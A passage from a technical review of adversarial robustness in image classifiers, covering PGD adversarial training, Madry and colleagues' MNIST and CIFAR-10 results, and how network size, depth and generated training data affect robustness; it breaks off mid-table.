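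$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_{\theta}L(\theta,x+\delta^{*},y).$$

The training program can therefore find the worst alteration, hold it fixed and compute an ordinary gradient without differentiating through the attack.

Neural networks break several of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires the loss to be continuously differentiable in θ, but max-pooling and units that replace negative numbers with zero give it kinks. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks take up no volume in parameter space, so training should never land exactly on one.

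The theorem also requires an exact maximizer, while PGD finds only an approximate local one. The researchers answer that PGD's result is the true maximum over some smaller region around it, and the theorem applies to an attacker restricted to that region. The update then makes progress against this adversarial example, even if another one elsewhere has a higher loss. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says that the theorem does not strictly apply, but that the training seems to work.

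The most interesting failure concerns uniqueness. When several alterations are equally bad, the theorem gives only the rate at which φ changes in a chosen direction h, and this depends on all of them:

$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta^{*}}\ h\cdot\nabla_{\theta}L(\theta,x+\delta^{*},y),$$

where δ* ranges over all the maximizers. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless stated, as a corollary, that stepping against the gradient at any single maximizer reduces the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient isn't zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that this is false.

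A counterexample in Cevher's lectures needs only one parameter. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1. The attacker's best result is

$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in[-1,1]}\theta\delta=|\theta|.$$

At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ is a maximizer. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, so by the corollary, lowering θ should reduce the worst-case loss. But the worst-case loss is |θ|, which rises whichever way θ moves. The original proof showed that the worst-case loss rises in the direction of the gradient and then assumed that it falls in the opposite direction, but at a kink like this one it can rise in both directions.

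Exact ties are probably rare in a real network, but the 100,000 restarts found many distant peaks of almost equal height. An update that lowers one of these peaks may soon leave another as the highest. Latorre and colleagues designed a method that combines several maximizers to find a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. On CIFAR-10 it increased robustness faster early in training and was more stable than the PGD baseline. PGD training still did better on networks with the usual components (units that zero out negative values, and batch normalization), a result the researchers say current theory can't explain.

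The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from experiments. In the original experiments, the adversarial loss on the training images fell steadily during training. Proofs cover much simpler settings. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, prove how many steps training needs for two-layer networks of any width, but they assume that a linear classifier could separate the data, and their attack uses a modified loss. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that even with a linear classifier, training may never converge if the attacker and classifier take turns making their best response. Real training changes the parameters only slightly between attacks, so this result doesn't show that real training will fail in the same way.

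### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The table gives the accuracy of the group's main networks. The logit attack is PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which compares the correct and incorrect logits directly. For the last row, the researchers made the adversarial examples on a second network with the same design and training.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
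| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Strongest PGD | 89.3% (100 steps, best of 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| Logit attack | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |
| PGD examples from a second copy | 95.7% (100 steps, best of 20 starts) | 64.2% (7 steps) |

After ordinary training, the same MNIST design reached 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM. Adversarial training therefore greatly improved robustness while barely lowering clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy by about eight points, and the attacker still succeeded on nearly half of the images the network had classified correctly. Mądry and colleagues called this "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to do better. They published their code and trained networks and invited others to attack the networks.

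### How the MNIST network works, and the withdrawn ℓ2 result

The MNIST network is small enough to inspect, and Mądry and colleagues found that much of its defence comes from simple thresholding in the first layer. That layer has 32 filters but uses only three of them, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter turns a pixel value x into max(0, αx − β) for constants α and β, so it outputs zero for every pixel below a certain brightness. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, a black pixel that the attacker raises from 0 to 0.3 still produces zero. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so these thresholds remove most of the attack and keep most of the digit.

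A second network, trained the same way from a different random start, learned the same kind of filter. But thresholds weren't enough without adversarial training. When the group built these features into networks by hand, PGD fooled the networks on every test image. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) came close to the best robustness of the time by adding a thresholding layer and changing nothing else, but at a budget of only 0.1.

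With adversarial training, accuracy on MNIST drops sharply just above the training budget of ε = 0.3, whereas on CIFAR-10 it declines smoothly as the attack budget grows. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, compared the released MNIST network with one that simply rounds every pixel to black or white. The median change needed to fool either network was 0.34, but at a budget of 0.3 the adversarially trained network had 88% accuracy and the rounding network had 64%.

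The thresholds also led Mądry and colleagues to a mistaken claim about ℓ2 attacks. An early version of their paper reported that the MNIST network kept quite good accuracy even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, a change large enough to confuse a person. In the final version, they said PGD had significantly overestimated this robustness. When a filter's input is below its threshold, its output and gradient are both zero, so the gradient doesn't indicate to PGD that changing the pixel could help. This hardly matters under the ℓ∞ budget, because the attacker can't raise a black pixel above the threshold anyway. An ℓ2 budget allows changes to a few pixels that are large enough to cross the threshold, but the gradient doesn't guide PGD towards them.

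Schott and colleagues used the Boundary Attack to expose the problem. The attack uses only the network's predicted labels. It starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The table gives results at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5.

| | Ordinary network | Network from Mądry's group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under an ℓ2 version of PGD | 13% | 88% |
| Accuracy under the Boundary Attack | 21% | 37% |
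| Accuracy under all ℓ2 attacks together | 8% | 35% |
| Median ℓ2 change needed to fool it | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The original paper had reported a median above 5. Training against ℓ∞ attacks brought some ℓ2 robustness, but far less than the PGD results had indicated. When the attacker could change a few pixels by any amount, the adversarially trained network was weaker than the ordinary one. Changing four pixels was typically enough to fool it, compared with nine for the ordinary network.

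### Separating boxes instead of points

Mądry and colleagues expected size to matter because a robust classifier has to learn a more complicated decision boundary. An ordinary classifier has to put each training image on the correct side of the boundary, while a robust one has to do the same for every image within the perturbation budget around it. If images had only two pixel values, an ℓ∞ budget of ε would make this region a square with sides of length 2ε. With d pixel values, it is a d-dimensional box.

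Boxes can be harder to separate than points. Put two points of one class at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and one point of another class at (2, 1). A horizontal line at height 0.5 separates them. Now let ε = 0.9. The boxes around the first two points reach up to height 0.9, and the box around the third reaches down to 0.1, so the line cuts through all three. No other straight line works either, because the third box extends into the space between the other two. But the boxes don't overlap, so a boundary that bends down around the middle one can still separate them, and a network needs hidden units to make those bends.

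For a given budget and dataset, the lowest value the min-max objective can reach depends on which functions the network can represent. The drawing shows that a robust boundary can be more complicated than an ordinary one, but not how much more complicated it must be for real images, so the group ran experiments.

### The MNIST network, doubled four times

The smallest network in the MNIST experiment had a convolutional layer with 2 filters, another with 4 and a fully connected layer of 64 units. Mądry and colleagues repeatedly doubled all three widths, until the layers had 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 units, as in their main MNIST network. At each size they trained one network on clean digits, one on FGSM examples and one on PGD examples, with ε = 0.3.

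The smallest networks could learn to classify digits accurately under ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave the same answer for every image. This is a sensible solution to the min-max problem for a network that can't do better. A network that ignores its input and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and no attacker can raise it. A network that is accurate but fragile has a loss near zero on clean digits, but if an attacker can push the probability of the correct label down to 0.001, its adversarial loss is 6.9. PGD training minimizes only the adversarial loss, so it favors the constant answer.

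With PGD training, the adversarial loss fell as the networks grew, and the larger ones became both accurate and robust. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that adversarial training needs more capacity than ordinary training, because the same small networks were large enough for the ordinary task. It remains unclear why the extra width helped. The main network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, fewer than the 4 that a network an eighth as wide would have had. The later layers may have needed the width, or training may have needed it to find a good solution.

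FGSM training gave no robustness to PGD at this large budget because of label leaking. Under ordinary training, larger networks resisted one-step attacks better, especially at small budgets, which the researchers summarized as "capacity alone helps".

### The CIFAR-10 network, widened tenfold

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared two residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. The wide network had ten times as many filters as the simple one in every layer except the first, so it had roughly a hundred times as many parameters. The PGD column gives accuracy under the 20-step attack with ε = 8/255. The last column gives each network's average loss on its training images, which were clean, FGSM or PGD images depending on the row.

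| Training | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.00357 |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.00371 |
| FGSM | Simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.00557 |
| PGD | Simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

The FGSM rows support the suspicion about one-step training. Widening the network added 4.2 points of accuracy against FGSM, the attack used in training, but none against PGD. Someone who tested these two networks only with FGSM would have concluded that size made adversarial training more effective.

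Under ordinary training, the wide network did better against both attacks, but it still misclassified more than 96% of the PGD examples. Training method mattered far more than width. Switching the simple network from ordinary to PGD training raised its accuracy on PGD examples by 42.9 points, and widening the PGD-trained network added another 2.1 points.

The group also reported that larger networks are harder to fool with examples made on other networks. When they doubled the number of filters in the main MNIST network's convolutional layers and used ordinary training, accuracy on PGD examples made on a second copy rose from 26% to 35%. The CIFAR-10 results are mixed, as the next table shows for PGD examples made on a second copy of each network.

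| Training | Simple network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | 40.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 57.7% | 64.2% |

Widening the network helped only with PGD training, and even then most of the wide network's advantage came from its higher clean accuracy. Under attack, the simple network kept 73% of its clean accuracy and the wide one kept 74%.

### A much lower training loss, a little more robustness

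In the CIFAR-10 experiment, width had its largest effect on the training loss. Under PGD training, the loss fell from 1.11 for the simple network to 0.0218 for the wide one, a factor of about 50. These averages correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 33% and 98% for the correct label. A network's loss on any image it misclassifies is at least ln 2 (about 0.69), so the wide network got at most about 3% of its adversarial training images wrong. It had almost completely solved the problem it was trained on, while the simple network was still far from doing so.

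Very little of this carried over to new images. On the test set, robust accuracy rose from 43.7% to 45.8%, while clean accuracy rose almost four times as much, from 79.4% to 87.3%. The gain in robust accuracy against the weaker seven-step attack was similarly small, from 47.1% to 50.0%.

The wide network's ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy, Kurakin and colleagues' measure of robustness, was 0.52, slightly lower than the simple network's 0.55. The wide network classified more images correctly before the attack, but PGD then made it misclassify a slightly larger share of those images. The better measure depends on the purpose. A user who cares about accuracy under attack should prefer the wide network, but that accuracy doesn't show that width made individual correct answers harder to overturn.

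The gain of 2.1 points is also small compared with the uncertainty. The paper reports one network per setting, so it doesn't show how much robust accuracy varies between training runs. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack later lowered the released wide network's measured robust accuracy by 3 points, more than the gap between the two networks, but they did not test the simple network.

Schmidt and colleagues, who included Mądry, then studied the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. A wide CIFAR-10 network fitted the training set almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, about 50 points lower. The gap was small on MNIST. They suspected that CIFAR-10 has too few images for robust learning. To support this, they analysed a simplified problem in which each class is a cloud of points around its own centre in d dimensions. A single example can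 be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but for a fixed perturbation size, a robust one needs a number of examples that grows roughly with √d. This lower bound holds for every learning method and model, so using a larger network cannot remove it.

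## Does size help a network trained only on ordinary data?

Mądry and colleagues wrote that "capacity alone helps" because their wider networks resisted one-step attacks better after ordinary training. The gain nearly vanished against the multi-step attack PGD. Kurakin and colleagues, also using one-step attacks, found that ordinarily trained networks were most robust at an intermediate width. Later experiments also disagree, partly because they measure different things. Wider networks seem to need somewhat larger changes to the input before they fail, and large models cope better with noise, blur and partly covered images. But ordinarily trained networks of every size fail almost completely against a white-box attack with a typical perturbation budget.

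### Wider networks and smaller gradients

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, widened a seven-layer convolutional network in steps and trained each version on unaltered images, separately for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They then took the test images each network classified correctly and measured what share it still got right under attack. This share clearly rose with width under FGSM and PGD but not under Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, and they concluded that extra capacity brings no real robustness.

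They attributed the difference to the size of the gradients. On all three datasets, the typical gradient of the loss with respect to the image shrank as the networks grew. FGSM and PGD follow this gradient, while the Carlini–Wagner attack uses a different loss, computed from the logits.

Gradients can shrink without any gain in robustness. With two labels, let g be the gap between the correct and the incorrect logit, and p the probability of the correct label. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss J is then

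$$\nabla_x J = -(1-p)\,\nabla_x g.$$

Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99. Doubling both logits raises this to about 0.9999, so the factor 1 − p falls about a hundredfold while the gradient of g only doubles. The loss gradient becomes about 50 times smaller, but the decision boundary and the adversarial examples stay the same.

This can't be the whole explanation. FGSM and ℓ∞ PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry, so a gradient 50 times smaller produces the same step. The attacks weaken only if the gradients round to zero or point in unhelpful directions, and the median gradient sizes that Sun and colleagues report don't show whether either happened. Smaller gradients can also accompany real robustness. When Sun and colleagues enlarged the training set instead of the network, the gradients also shrank, but resistance to the Carlini–Wagner attack eventually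 rose.

The Carlini–Wagner result is also limited, because Sun and colleagues report how often the attack succeeded but not how much it had to change the images. In its usual form, the attack has no limit on the size of the change and searches for the smallest one that works. It can therefore succeed on nearly every image for two networks even if one of them requires changes twice as large.

### Stronger attacks on wider networks

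Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, replicated the findings of Mądry's group on network size, but argued that size may not be enough for full robustness. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, objected that neither Borji nor Mądry's group had checked whether PGD was working properly on the larger networks.

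They trained three network designs at ten widths each, keeping the depth and training procedure fixed. A fully connected network and a convolutional network classified MNIST digits, and a residual network classified CIFAR-10 images. They attacked 1,000 test images over a range of maximum perturbation sizes, first with PGD and then with AutoAttack. They also ran six automated checks for known ways in which gradient attacks fail.

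The checks found no problems, and the wider networks made fewer errors under both attacks. Robustness kept improving even where extra width no longer improved clean accuracy. These results are good evidence that the wider networks don't just appear more robust because their gradients are small, since AutoAttack's random search uses no gradients and would have exposed that.

Gupta and colleagues summarize each network by the area under its error curve across all budgets. A wider network can score better on this measure by resisting very small changes, yet still fail completely at the usual budget.

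Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, measured distances directly. For an image x and a classifier f, they define the margin as the ℓ2 length of the smallest change that alters the answer, and average it over the data:

$$h_f(x)=\inf\{\|x-z\|_2 : f(z)\neq f(x)\}, \qquad S(f)=\mathbb{E}\,[h_f(x)].$$

Rescaling the logits changes a gradient but not this average, S(f). Computing S(f) exactly is infeasible for networks of realistic size, so the researchers ran several ℓ2 attacks at increasing budgets and recorded the smallest successful change for each test image. They trained fully connected networks with layers of 128 to 2,048 units, and convolutional networks with widths of up to 1,024, until each classified at least 99% of its training images correctly. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

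The average distance generally grew with width and then levelled off, except in a set of eight-layer MNIST networks, where it first fell. Von Berg and colleagues traced this to training time. The narrowest networks had needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% accuracy, and the widest only two. Training pushes the boundary further from the images even after the network classifies them correctly, so the extra passes gave the narrow networks an advantage. When every network trained for seven passes, the distance rose with width throughout.

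Even so, the attacks succeeded on more than 90% of images at every network size within the largest budget tested, an ℓ2 length of 2. That is four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so the result doesn't rule out some robustness at smaller budgets. The average distance also includes images that the network misclassifies before any attack, which were about half of the CIFAR-10 test set for the fully connected networks. A longer distance isn't useful for those images because the network's answer is already wrong.

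### A small network and one over 300 times its size

Comparisons between different designs show that other factors can easily outweigh size. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) tested networks that label every pixel of a photograph as, for example, road, car or pedestrian. They worried that the findings of Mądry's group would have serious safety implications for small networks on embedded devices, such as those in vehicles.

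Arnab and colleagues compared three networks on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. E-Net's parameters take up 1.5 MB, ICNet's 30.1 MB and Dilated-Net's 512.6 MB, or roughly 0.4 million, 8 million and 130 million parameters at four bytes each. They measured accuracy by intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area the two cover. To compare networks with different clean scores, they divided each network's score under attack by its clean score.

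By this measure, the attacks damaged all three networks to a similar degree. Dilated-Net did better only against one-step attacks with a budget of at least 4 brightness levels. Its size gave it no clear advantage under the iterative attack. Adding an extra module to Dilated-Net made it more accurate on clean images but slightly less robust.

The three networks differ in much more than size. Both small ones rely heavily on residual connections, and in the same study, segmentation networks built on a residual design were more robust than versions built on an older design. E-Net might have been even more robust if it were larger. Arnab and colleagues accepted that higher capacity may help, but concluded that parameter count can't predict which of two different designs will be more robust. The most robust network they tested was neither the largest nor the most accurate.

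### White-box attacks on large pretrained models

Today's vision models are much larger and train on far more images. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent comparison by size in *Dithering Defense*. They attacked three versions of DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that learn from unlabelled images. The models had to find photographs of the same Oxford landmark in a large collection. The score is mean average precision, which reaches 100 if every correct photograph ranks above every wrong one.

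The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 3/255 and had 50 steps to push the model's internal description as far as possible from that of the original image. Besides PGD, the researchers used MI-FGSM, which carries momentum from one step to the next, and SIA, which averages the gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image.

| Parameters | Clean | PGD | MI-FGSM | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
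| 21 million | 84.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 86 million | 88.17 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 300 million | 88.91 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 1.56 |

PGD reduced all three models to the same near-zero score. Against SIA, the largest model scored less than one point higher with 14 times as many parameters, a gain of no practical value. Belousov and colleagues concluded that larger capacity alone offers no protection. They ran the classification test only on the smallest model, where PGD cut accuracy from 94.89% to 0%.

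Other tests of large models have had similar results, though few vary size alone. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports a robust accuracy of only 0.29% for undefended CLIP on one of its test datasets. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) compares two image encoders inside LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. The larger encoder, a ViT-L/14 with ordinary training on a large dataset, had minimal resistance to white-box attacks. The smaller one, an adversarially trained ViT-B/16, was moderately robust but did worse on clean images.

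Models that combine vision and language can appear more robust. Belousov and colleagues also attacked PaliGemma, which has about 3 billion parameters. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 95.94% to 82.44% under PGD and 70.97% under SIA. On questions that were neither yes-or-no nor about numbers, it fell from 77.12% to 51.79% and 32.70% under the same two attacks, respectively. These figures don't show that size protected the model, because the attack only distorted the image encoder's output and didn't aim at wrong answers, and a model that guesses will get many yes-or-no questions right. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), PGD reduced accuracy more for LLaVA-1.5-13B than for the somewhat smaller Llama 3.2 Vision, but Llama started with lower clean accuracy, and the two models differ in design and training.

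### Milder disturbances

Size looks much more useful when nobody tailors the disturbance to the network. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 pretrained vision models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters. They used six kinds of altered ImageNet photographs:

- random changes in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
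- partly transparent circles laid over the image
- partly transparent patterns of polygons
- the main object cut out and placed on a black or noisy background
- noise, blur, weather effects and digital corruption
- paintings, sketches, embroidery and other renditions of the same kinds of object

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change, averaged over the six categories. Across the 36 models, it fell with the number of parameters N roughly as

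$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} N.$$

For a model with 100 million parameters, log₁₀ N is 8 and the formula gives 141.18 − 107.12, or about 34%. For one with a billion parameters, it gives 141.18 − 120.51, or about 21%. Each tenfold increase in size goes with a drop of about 13.4 percentage points. Individual models can be far from the line. The largest DINOv2 model, with 1.14 billion parameters, had a success rate of 10.3%, about half of what the formula predicts. The formula can't hold for all model sizes, because it reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters.

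Zimmerli and colleagues call these changes black-box attacks, but they make them without using a network's gradients or searching for its weak points. They apply the same kinds of change to every model, and many of the changes are easy to see. They say that the trend still needs to be tested against gradient-based attacks, and the DINOv2 results of Belousov and colleagues suggest that it doesn't hold there.

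The trend may also not be due to size alone, because the larger models had usually trained on more images. When Zimmerli and colleagues included both factors in one formula, a tenfold increase in parameters was still associated with a drop of 12.53 points in the attack success rate, compared with 0.46 for a tenfold increase in data. But the formula includes only the number of training images, not their quality, and it leaves out architecture and training method. Four CLIP models with the same basic architecture and 427.6 million parameters each had average attack success rates from 18.5% to 27.1%, depending on their training data. By the first formula, a model would have to be more than four times as large to improve that much. The DINOv2 family provides stronger evidence for an effect of size, because its four models all trained on the same 142 million images and robustness increased with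 size.

Size helps less consistently on video. *MVTamperBench* (2024) tested vision-language models on tampered video clips and found that the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL did much better than the 7-billion one. But the 72-billion Molmo model did worse than the smaller Molmo models, and the smallest of these, with one billion parameters, outperformed several mid-sized models from other families.

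In tests by Belousov and colleagues, model size started to matter once a defence made the attack less precise. The defence reduced each colour channel of the attacked images to three brightness levels and spread the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, a printing technique called dithering. This broke up the attack's carefully aligned changes and left something closer to noise. Under SIA, the retrieval scores recovered to 72.03, 82.76 and 88.85 for the small, medium and large models. The attacker did not plan for the dithering, so these scores don't measure worst-case robustness, but they suggest that larger models tolerate the leftover noise better.

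### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Tests with noise or fixed masks measure average-case robustness, the chance that a disturbance δ drawn from some distribution Q causes an error. An adversarial attack tests the worst case, which is whether any change in the allowed set S causes one:

$$\text{average case: } \Pr_{\delta\sim Q}\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y\big] \qquad\qquad \text{worst case: } \max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y\big].$$

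Here **1** equals 1 if the classifier f gets the altered image wrong and 0 otherwise. The two measures can differ widely even for a short list of fixed disturbances. On average, the disturbances fooled the most robust of the four CLIP models 18.5% of the time, but the most opaque circles fooled it 69.8% of the time. A white-box attacker has vastly more changes to choose from and can use gradients to choose among them.

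A linear classifier shows how extra size could greatly improve the average case without improving the worst case. Suppose the input is a 224×224 colour photograph and the weights all have the same magnitude. If changing every pixel value by ε with random signs typically shifts the score by s, then by the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, an attacker who aligns the signs with the weights shifts it by 388s.

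Suppose a small classifier's score is 1.5s from the boundary and a larger one's is 3s, where s is the standard deviation of the change in score caused by random changes to the input. Random changes then fool the small one about 6.7% of the time and the larger one about 0.13%, a fiftyfold improvement. The larger one also does better on the measure of von Berg and colleagues, because its boundary is twice as far away. But an attacker needs only 0.4% of the perturbation budget to fool the small classifier and 0.8% to fool the larger one, so both have a robust accuracy of zero. To withstand the full budget, the larger classifier would need a margin about 130 times as wide.

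## How far does robustness rise as adversarially trained networks grow?

Adversarially trained networks become more robust as they grow, but slowly. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, increasing the number of parameters sevenfold raises robust accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The best score rose much more, from 44.0% under AutoAttack for the network from Mądry's group to 73.7% in 2024, mostly because of extra training images and better training methods.

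In 2020, Gowal, Qin and colleagues combined larger networks with extra photographs (*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*). In 2021, much the same group, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, replaced the photographs with computer-generated images (*Improving Robustness using Generated Data*). *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used a better image generator. In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues worked out how to divide a computing budget between network size and data (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*).

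| Work | Network | Parameters | Extra training images | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | None | 57.20% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | Unlabelled photographs | 65.88% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 100 million generated | 66.10% |
| *Better Diffusion Models*, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
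| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 300 million generated | 71.59% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 300 million generated | 73.71% |

The first four networks are the same size, but their scores span 13.5 points. The fifth is less than a third of their size and does better than all four.

### Deeper networks on ImageNet

The clearest evidence on depth comes from *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale*, in which Xie and Yuille (2020) trained networks of up to 638 layers on ImageNet. Their attack targeted one of the 1,000 classes at random and used 2,000 steps of PGD to make the network predict it, changing each pixel value by up to 16 levels. This limit is four times the usual one for ImageNet, but forcing one particular label is harder than causing any mistake, so these scores aren't comparable with AutoAttack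 scores.

Xie and Yuille first had to fix their training method, because a 152-layer network trained on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images classified 56.2% of images correctly under a 10-step attack but only 20.9% under the 2,000-step one. They traced the drop to batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity using the mean and variance of the current batch of images. Clean and adversarial images produce very different means and variances, so statistics from a mixed batch suit neither. Training on adversarial images alone raised accuracy under the long attack to 39.2%. Using the same fixed statistics in the last ten passes of training as in testing raised it further to 42.2%.

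They then added layers and changed nothing else. All the networks in the table had adversarial training.

| Layers | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the 2,000-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

With ordinary training, increasing depth from 152 to 338 layers raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points, and accuracy had largely stopped improving by 200 layers. With adversarial training, the same increase raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, and robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks usually considered deep are still too shallow for adversarial training.

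Increasing depth from 152 to 638 layers raised the adversarially trained networks' accuracy by 4.5 points under attack and 5.1 points on clean images. Robust accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.5% of clean accuracy. The deeper networks therefore learned more from the attacked images, but an attacker could overturn almost as large a share of their correct answers. The added depth also helped less than removing clean images from training, which had added 18.3 points.

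### Width and depth on CIFAR-10

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks on CIFAR-10 to separate the effect of size from everything else. They started from a WideResNet-28-10 and changed one part of the training at a time. For most settings, they trained two networks and kept the one that was more robust on held-out images. They tested it with AutoAttack's two PGD variants or similar attacks.

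They ran each experiment with and without 500,000 extra photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. An ordinarily trained classifier had chosen and labelled the photographs that most resembled the CIFAR-10 classes. The table gives robust accuracy for five of the twelve sizes. The parameter counts for the middle three and the last are calculated from the layer sizes.

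| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 only | With extra photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| WideResNet-46-10 | 65 million | 52.02% | 59.40% |
| WideResNet-28-20 | 146 million | 51.78% | 59.90% |
| WideResNet-46-15 | 147 million | 52.74% | 60.56% |
| WideResNet-46-20 | 262 million | 53.24% | 61.14% |

The largest network's robust accuracy was 2.4 points higher than the smallest's without the photographs and 2.7 points higher with them. These gains are well above the noise, because ten training runs of the smallest network varied by only about a quarter of a point. Some smaller increases in size lowered robust accuracy, though. Widening the 34-layer network from 10 to 15 times the basic width reduced it from 51.18% to 51.12% on CIFAR-10 alone.

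Robustness depends on a network's shape as well as its size. WideResNet-28-20 and WideResNet-46-15 have almost the same number of parameters and take about the same time to train, but WideResNet-46-15, which is deeper, was more robust by 0.96 points without the photographs and 0.66 points with them.

The next table compares size with the other changes, each made separately to WideResNet-28-10.

| Change | Gain, CIFAR-10 only | Gain, with extra photographs |
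|---|---|---|
| Seven times as many parameters (WideResNet-46-20) | 2.4 points | 2.7 points |
| Weight averaging | 1.3 points | 0.7 points |
| TRADES loss | 1.1 points | 1.0 points |
| SiLU activation | 0.6 points | 1.1 points |

Weight averaging means testing the network with a running average of its parameters instead of their final values. SiLU is a smooth alternative to the usual unit that replaces negative numbers with zero. TRADES is a training loss that rewards correct answers on clean images and penalizes any change in the network's output under attack:

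$$\text{loss}(f(x),y)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the output probabilities on the attacked image differ from those on the clean one, and β is the weight of the penalty.

Increasing the network's size was the most effective of these changes, but the extra photographs helped far more, adding 7.6 points to the smallest network. With a set of photographs that the researchers collected themselves, robust accuracy rose from 57.29% with 200,000 photographs to 59.12% with 500,000, then fell to 58.89% with a million, probably because the later additions resembled the CIFAR-10 classes less closely.

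With all the improvements combined, WideResNet-28-10 reached 62.80% and WideResNet-70-16 reached 65.88%. The larger network was 15.1 points above the original baseline, and about 3.1 of those points came from its size.

Weaker attacks can overstate a large network's robustness. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with a different loss, called MART, scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD, which would have been a record by a wide margin, but the stronger attacks cut this to 60.63%.

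### Generated training images

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues showed that generated images could replace it, even when the generator was trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

The researchers first train an image generator and an ordinary classifier on the original images. The generator then produces a million or more new images, and the classifier labels them. Finally, the researchers adversarially train a new network on a mixture of original and generated images.

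The generated images help, even though the generator was trained on no new photographs, because a robust network needs many more examples than an ordinary one, as Schmidt and colleagues had argued. The ordinary classifier, trained on the 50,000 images, labels 95.7% of test images correctly, and its labels on the generated images pass some of what it learned to the robust network. Standard ways of varying the training images help less because the resulting images are too close to the originals. When the researchers blended pairs of training images, 90% of the blends were closer to a training image than to any test image or other blend.

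The best generator they tried was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an image appears. With a million extra images from different sources, WideResNet-28-10 reached the following robust accuracies:

| Source of the extra images | Robust accuracy |
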